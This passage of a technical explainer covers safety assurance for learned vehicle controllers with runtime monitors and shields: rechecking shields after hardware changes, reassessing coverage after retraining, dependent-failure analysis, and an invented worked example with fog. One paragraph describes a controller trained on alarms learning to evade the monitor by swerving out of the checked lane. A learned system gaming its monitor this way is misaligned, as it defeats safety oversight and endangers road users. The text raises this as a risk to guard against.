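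Changes to the vehicle can invalidate the proof directly. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, trained controllers to steer a simple simulated vehicle around ten obstacles with a shield in place. The shield kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance

mv² / (2F)

where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the maximum braking force. They then changed the vehicle without telling the shield. Cutting the braking force from 2 units to 0.5, for instance, makes the true braking distance four times as long as the shield assumes.

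With the outdated shield, the vehicle crashed mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions in every configuration tested, without retraining. A fleet operator therefore needs to recheck a proven safety layer after changes such as new brakes or a heavier battery, even if the controller's software is the same. Stolz and colleagues propose linking the shield to the vehicle's engineering models, so that changing the mass in one model automatically updates the shield.

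### What to test after an update

For monitors whose coverage comes from measurement, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assesses a perception component and its monitor together. It reports the safety gain from the monitor and the residual hazard, the danger that remains with the monitor in use. In the Terrosi experiment, the corresponding gain fell from 0.45 to 0.24 prevented crashes per kilometre between checkpoints 2 and 5, while the remaining crashes increased.

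The remaining danger is a better basis than coverage for deciding whether to release an update. A fall in coverage may be harmless, as in version A of the invented example, and a developer could raise coverage by making the controller worse at avoiding stopped vehicles. A similar problem arises in research on memory errors in computers. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) show in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* that comparing programs by fault coverage can lead to the wrong conclusion, and they recommend comparing estimated numbers of failures instead.

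At each reassessment, developers can report coverage for each hazard type on a fixed list. If average coverage falls, developers could then trace the fall to a type, such as crossing pedestrians, that now makes up a larger share of the controller's mistakes. The list should contain hazard types and not just recordings, because an unchanged monitor produces the same outputs on the same old recordings after every update, even when the new controller makes very different mistakes.

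To combine the results, the developer must weight each type by how often the new controller creates it. Popov and Strigini warn against weighting by how often each kind of demand occurs in operation, which can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose 80 percent of the obstacles on the road are stopped vehicles and 20 percent are crossing pedestrians. Weighting by these shares gives a coverage of 89.2 percent, which predicts 2.7 accidents per million kilometres for version B instead of 7.6. If the new mix is not yet known, a cautious developer could use the lowest coverage of any type. This gives 12.5 accidents per million kilometres, which is too pessimistic but still a valid upper limit if the list is complete and the coverage of each type has not changed.

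Retraining can also change the monitor's coverage within a type. The retrained controller may handle most pedestrians and fail only with those who step out from behind a parked van, where the lidar detects them late. The 50 percent figure for the monitor's coverage of crossing pedestrians would then be too high. Finer categories reduce this problem, but each category needs its own tests.

Those tests require more driving as the controller improves. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor prevents at least 99 percent of collisions with stopped vehicles, it must prevent about 300 of them without a failure. The old controller in the example would take 3.3 million kilometres to create that many potential collisions, and the retrained versions would take 30 million. Simulation makes these distances easier to cover, but the Terrosi experiment still took 24,000 runs to test five controllers,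 even though they crashed often.

A first step that takes less work than a full reassessment is to run the old and new controllers on the same scenarios and list the situations that only the new one gets wrong. If any of these failures are of a type the safety layer covers poorly, that is a reason to hold back the update until a full reassessment. An empty list is encouraging but covers only the scenarios tested. New failures are likely enough to be worth checking for, since retraining does not always make the controller itself safer. *AutoRepair* (2023), which retrained neural controllers specifically to correct unsafe behaviour, improved safety in most of its tests but reduced it in some.

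### Training on the monitor's alarms

Alarms are an obvious source of training data because each marks a situation the controller may have handled badly. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on alarms would reduce coverage further.

Retraining a controller on its monitor's alarms can reduce the monitor's coverage without changing the accident rate. Suppose that the training removed every dangerous situation in which the monitor would have prevented an accident. The old controller's 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres would fall to the 5.9 that the monitor cannot handle. Coverage would be zero, but the accident rate would still be 5.9 per million kilometres. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the same limit in ordinary debugging, where faults remain in a program if nobody detects the failures they cause. It adds that testing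 two versions against each other can make each more reliable but the pair less diverse.

The vehicle would become more dangerous if the controller learned to avoid the alarm instead of the danger. For example, suppose training penalises every alarm and the monitor checks only the vehicle's own lane. The controller could then end an alarm by swerving into the next lane at the last moment, even if another car were there. Penalising collisions as well would discourage this, but only if enough collisions occurred in training.

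Another risk is that a controller trained with the safety layer active may never learn to avoid danger by itself. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a related effect as a benefit, since a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid an adversary. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with different safety layers and penalties, and tested them with the layer on and off. They concluded that training with a safety layer always carries a risk that the agent will depend on it, but they also found that penalising the layer's interventions was among the most effective ways to train safe agents.

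Other experiments gave conflicting results about how much an agent learns from training with a shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a game in which two snakes compete, and some lost 100 points whenever the shield blocked an action. When the researchers removed the shield after training, an agent trained without one outperformed all the others, including the penalized ones. This may be because the penalty applied to actions that might lead to a collision, so the agents had less experience of the actions that immediately caused one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), by contrast, agents that started with a shield continued to perform better than unshielded agents, even after losing it. Phasing out the shield still led to some safety violations, but considerably fewer than training without one.

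A controller's dependence on the safety layer may go unnoticed in service because the layer normally stays on. This dependence matters when the layer has a latent failure, such as the broken brake wire in the earlier example. A controller that has learned to rely on emergency braking will need that wire more often, so developers should also test each new version with the safety layer switched off.

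## How would an engineer analyse one design under both approaches?

The vehicle with a learned camera controller and a lidar braking layer is simple enough to analyse completely. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

The vehicle drives at up to 20 m/s on a road with gentle bends. Its cameras feed the learned controller, which commands the steering and throttle. A lidar feeds the monitor, which checks every 0.3 seconds whether the vehicle can still stop in time and applies the brakes if it can't. The controller and monitor run on separate computers. Either of two brake units can slow the vehicle at 8 m/s², so the vehicle needs up to 31 metres to stop, including the distance it travels between checks. Springs apply the brakes if the power fails. A mechanical limiter holds sideways acceleration to 0.5 m/s². The vehicle stays parked when the air is colder than 5 °C, because the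 monitor's braking calculation would be wrong on ice.

### The deterministic pass

The engineer first assumes that the controller issues the worst possible command at the worst moment, then adds one more problem at a time to the safety layer or to both channels.

| Type | Added to the worst command | Result | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The limiter gives the monitor just enough time to stop the vehicle | Yes |
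| Single failure | The lidar goes silent | The monitor treats missing data as an obstacle and brakes | Yes |
| Single failure | The monitor's computer stops | A watchdog timer applies the brakes | Yes |
| Single failure | One brake unit fails | The other stops the vehicle | Yes |
| Single failure | The lidar keeps resending an old scan | The monitor calculates with an empty road | No |
| Single failure | The steering limiter fails | The vehicle reaches oncoming traffic in 0.9 seconds | No |
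| Latent failure | The brake command wire broke weeks ago | The monitor detects the danger, but the brakes stay off | No |
| Shared cause | The common power supply fails | Springs apply the brakes | Yes |
| Shared cause | Mud covers the cameras and the lidar | The lidar returns nothing, so the monitor brakes | Yes |
| Shared cause | Dense fog | Both sensors lose range | No |

Three of the four unsafe cases have simple remedies. Time stamps let the monitor reject old scans. The engineer can add a second limiter in case the first fails, and test both at every start. The engineer can also reverse the signal on the wire, so that the brakes stay off only while the monitor keeps sending a "release" command. A broken wire then stops the vehicle at once, which reveals the fault.

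Fog has no such remedy within the existing design. Suppose it cuts the distance at which the lidar detects a pedestrian to 15 metres. The vehicle covers 6 metres before the brakes act and has 9 metres left, so it reaches the pedestrian at

√(20² − 2 × 8 × 9) = 16 m/s

Fog is more dangerous here than mud because the lidar still works at short range in fog, so the monitor detects no fault.

In its guidance for aircraft, the FAA normally assigns a probability of 1 to any condition for which an aeroplane is designed, including landings in very low visibility. It also generally rejects designs in which a single failure plus an environmental condition can cause a catastrophe. By that standard, a vehicle that may operate in fog has to survive a controller error in fog. This is stricter than an analysis that leaves fog off its list of credible failures because fog is weather and not a failure.

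### The search for shared causes

The deterministic pass covers only the shared causes that somebody has put on the list. Dependent-failure analysis is a systematic search for others. An engineer can carry it out in five steps:

1. List the pairs of parts that must not fail together, such as the controller and the monitor.
2. Go through a checklist of things that each pair could have in common.
3. For each shared item, describe how it could defeat both parts and whether anyone would notice.
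4. Remove the shared item, protect against it, or enter it in the probability calculation as a separate event.
5. Repeat the search whenever the design, a supplier or the software changes.

The checklists come from several industries. Part 9 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has a clause on analysing dependent failures and an annex on identifying them. *DFA failure initiators*, a working checklist from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, includes shared libraries, operating systems, memory and processing time, as well as development by the same people with the same tools.

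In aviation, the industry guide ARP4761, now revised as ARP4761A, gives detailed methods. The FAA describes three studies. A zonal analysis examines everything installed in one area of the aircraft, including how a maintenance mistake there could affect neighbouring systems. A particular-risk analysis traces the effects of one outside event, such as a tyre burst or a fluid leak, on every system it could reach. A common-mode analysis checks whether events the engineers treated as independent could result from the same error in specification, manufacture or maintenance.

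Part 6 of IEC 61508 adds the scored checklist that engineers use to estimate the beta factor. It predates most learned controllers. Govardhan Rao notes that a 2024 revision of the standard left this method unchanged, and has proposed 33 further questions to cover newer technology and safety culture. For a learned controller, the search also has to include training data and labels. Applied to the vehicle, it might give these results:

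| Possible link | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Both computers take their timing from one clock | Give each its own clock |
| Power | Both sensors use one battery | Keep the spring brakes and test them |
| Timing | Camera data can delay lidar data on a shared network | Give the lidar its own connection |
| Location | Both sensors sit behind one heated window | Move the lidar outside |
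| Live data | The controller and the monitor use the same speed sensor | Add a second sensor for the monitor |
| Suppliers | One company's software library processes both sensors' data | Replace it in one channel |
| Maintenance | One technician aligns both sensors against the same target | Use separate targets and compare the results |
| Updates | One update changes the settings of both channels | Update and test them separately |
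| Training data | Developers set the monitor's noise filter using the controller's clear-weather training drives | Record new drives, including some in fog |
| Labels | The test labels for both channels leave out half-hidden pedestrians | Have another team label a sample |
| Weather | Fog shortens the range of both sensors | Enter it in the calculation |

A shared clock is a standard example of a common cause in Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety-Critical IP and SoCs*. For learned models, *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of two networks that fail together because one camera feeds both.

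The training-data row applies even though the monitor is a conventional program, because someone has to choose its thresholds, and recordings without fog can mislead that person as well as the network. Recordings from a few drives in light mist would not be enough either. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment with separate object detectors trained for five fog densities, which performed significantly worse at densities other than their own. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the data for verification, which also makes it less likely that training and test data have the same gaps.

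An engineer who follows only ISO 26262 could still overlook the fog. The standard addresses malfunctions and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, and in fog both sensors work as designed. ISO 21448 covers fog because it addresses situations beyond a system's capabilities. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) warn that overlapping standards can leave gaps in responsibility, and they describe the single framework that BMW used for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road.

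Engineers using the BMW framework also test suspected causes by experiment. In a worked example with simulated measurements, they examine whether an obstacle's position and orientation, the vehicle's speed, and rain affect how far away a sensor detects the obstacle. They first change one factor at a time and find, in 100 runs, that position and speed matter. They then try all 16 combinations of high and low values and find, in 96 runs, that orientation matters too. The first test missed this because it varied orientation only at low speed, where orientation has no effect in the simulation. Tests of the lidar should therefore combine fog with darkness, speed and small obstacles. Werling and colleagues also keep any weak factor that affects several channels, since it may still raise the risk of the channels failing together.

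### The probabilistic pass

Suppose the controller creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and tests in clear weather show that the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 such situations. If the monitor did equally well in all conditions, the accident rate would be

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is one accident per million hours. Now suppose that 2 percent of the dangerous situations arise in dense fog, where the monitor misses half. The rate becomes

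0.98 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ + 0.02 × 10⁻³ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is about 11 accidents per million hours. Fog accounts for 10 of them, so 2 percent of the dangerous situations cause 91 percent of the accidents.

The average also understates the risk in fog. If fog makes up 0.5 percent of driving time, the vehicle has an accident about once every 500 hours in fog. For a failure that matters only in certain phases or operations of a flight, the FAA wants the risk to meet the target under those conditions, without averaging it over the whole flight. A regulator who applied this principle to the vehicle would require it to meet its target in fog, however safe it is in clear weather.

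The engineer can now compare possible improvements. The table gives the accidents per million hours for each, assuming that retraining leaves the monitor's coverage in each condition unchanged. The engineer would have to test that assumption.

| Change | Outside fog | In fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 10 | 11.0 |
| Halve the monitor's misses outside fog | 0.49 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Retrain the controller to create half as many dangerous situations outside fog | 0.49 | 10 | 10.5 |
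| Retrain it to create half as many in fog | 0.98 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Add a sensor that cuts the monitor's misses in fog to 5 percent | 0.98 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Do not operate in fog | 0.98 | 0 | About 1.0 for the remaining hours |

Making the monitor twice as good in ordinary conditions reduces the accident rate by less than 5 percent, while the two changes that address its weakness in fog reduce the rate by more than 80 percent.

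### How much depends on the guessed 2 percent?

The share of dangerous situations that arise in fog is hard to measure because the controller seldom creates dangerous situations. In 100,000 hours of test driving, it would create about 100. If 2 of these arose in fog, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share would run from about 0.2 to 7 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for these two limits, again in accidents per million hours.

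| Share in fog | Present design | Half the misses outside fog | Added sensor | No driving in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 11.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7% | 35.9 | 35.5 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

The estimate for the present design varies 18-fold, so it is a poor basis for claiming that the vehicle meets a numerical target. The choice of remedy is much more certain. Adding the sensor prevents more accidents than halving the ordinary misses if more than about 1 in 900 dangerous situations arise in fog. The guess of 2 percent is about 18 times that threshold.

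In its guidance, the FAA asks applicants who cannot validate critical data to build in extra caution or show that the uncertainty does not change their conclusions. The vehicle's analysis meets this standard for choosing a remedy, but not for estimating the accident rate.

The monitor's miss rate in fog is easier to measure because it is high. If the monitor misses half of 100 staged encounters in fog, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The staged encounters still have to resemble the ones the controller would create.

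### What each pass found and missed

The deterministic pass found the old scans, the weak steering limiter, the broken wire and the fog without using any failure rates. But it treated the monitor as perfect unless the engineer added a problem, so it left out the monitor's ordinary misses, which cause about one accident per million hours. It also gave the engineer no way to rank the unsafe cases.

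Only the search for shared causes found the common training drives and labels, which would not appear on a wiring diagram. The search cannot determine how much each link matters, and it can produce far more findings than a project has money to fix.

The probabilistic analysis showed that fog dominates the risk and that a better monitor in clear weather would hardly help. But its first result, one accident per million hours, left out fog and was too low by a factor of 11. It looked as precise as the second result, and nothing in the arithmetic showed that fog was missing. The second result could also be missing a hazard. If spray from trucks is as harmful as fog and accounts for another 2 percent of dangerous situations, the true rate is about 21 accidents per million hours.

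Testing each sensor separately can give the same false confidence. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a vehicle brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the vehicle fails to brake in about 11 of every million encounters. But 1,000 encounters in which no two sensors miss the same pedestrian show only that such joint misses are probably rarer than 3 in 1,000.

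### An order of remedies

The example suggests the following order:

1. Expose hidden failures and separate shared parts.
2. Restrict operation in conditions that defeat both channels.
3. Add a sensor that works in those conditions.
4. Train the controller to create less danger there.
5. Improve the monitor's performance in ordinary conditions.

The engineer addresses hidden failures first because fixing them is often cheap and doesn't require an estimate of how often fog occurs. Suppose the original brake wire breaks once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 4,000 hours. It is then broken 1/500 of the time on average, which adds 2 accidents per million hours, twice as many as the monitor's ordinary misses cause. Testing the wire every 10 hours would reduce the added accidents to 0.005 per million hours.

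Restricting operation comes second because it needs no new obstacle sensors and removes most of the risk whether fog accounts for 0.2 or 7 percent of the dangerous situations. In their simplified example, Werling and colleagues similarly assume that in extreme weather the driver takes over or the vehicle carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The restriction works only if the vehicle recognises fog, and the National Academies point out that a learned detector for this purpose makes errors of its own. If the detector recognises fog in 90 percent of the cases that matter, the vehicle still has about 2 accidents per million hours, no better than with the added sensor. A simple instrument that measures how strongly the air scatters light would be better, since it need not use either channel's software.

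A fog bank can also appear while the vehicle is moving, and stopping in the road may cause a rear-end collision. The vehicle could slow down instead. With a detection distance of 15 metres, it can stop in time from about 13 m/s. The National Academies recommend this kind of caution when perception is uncertain, but the monitor would need a reliable estimate of the lidar's detection distance.

Radar is the obvious candidate for the added sensor. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) reports that combinations including radar performed better in fog and snow, while the camera-lidar combination deteriorated significantly in precipitation. But radar is not fully independent of lidar. According to *RAF* (2026), both receive fewer returns in severe weather, sometimes only a few points from an object. Werling and colleagues add that both can struggle to distinguish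 stationary objects from the background.

The engineer should therefore test the radar on obstacles that the lidar misses in fog. To reduce the monitor's miss rate from 50 to 5 percent, the radar has to detect 90 percent of those obstacles. If it detects only 60 percent, the monitor's miss rate is 20 percent and the accident rate is about 5 per million hours instead of 2.

The radar must also be able to trigger the brakes alone. Under a two-out-of-three vote among camera, lidar and radar, a camera and lidar blinded by fog would outvote a correct radar. Letting any one sensor trigger the brakes avoids this but causes more false alarms, especially since radar provides only coarse shapes, as *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes.

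Training the controller on foggy drives comes fourth. It addresses the source of the danger, but halving the number of dangerous situations in fog would still leave 6 accidents per million hours. Improving the monitor in ordinary conditions comes last only because fog accounts for most of the accidents. Once the vehicle no longer drives in fog, the monitor's misses in ordinary conditions cause almost all the remaining accidents in the calculation, and halving those misses would nearly halve the accident rate.
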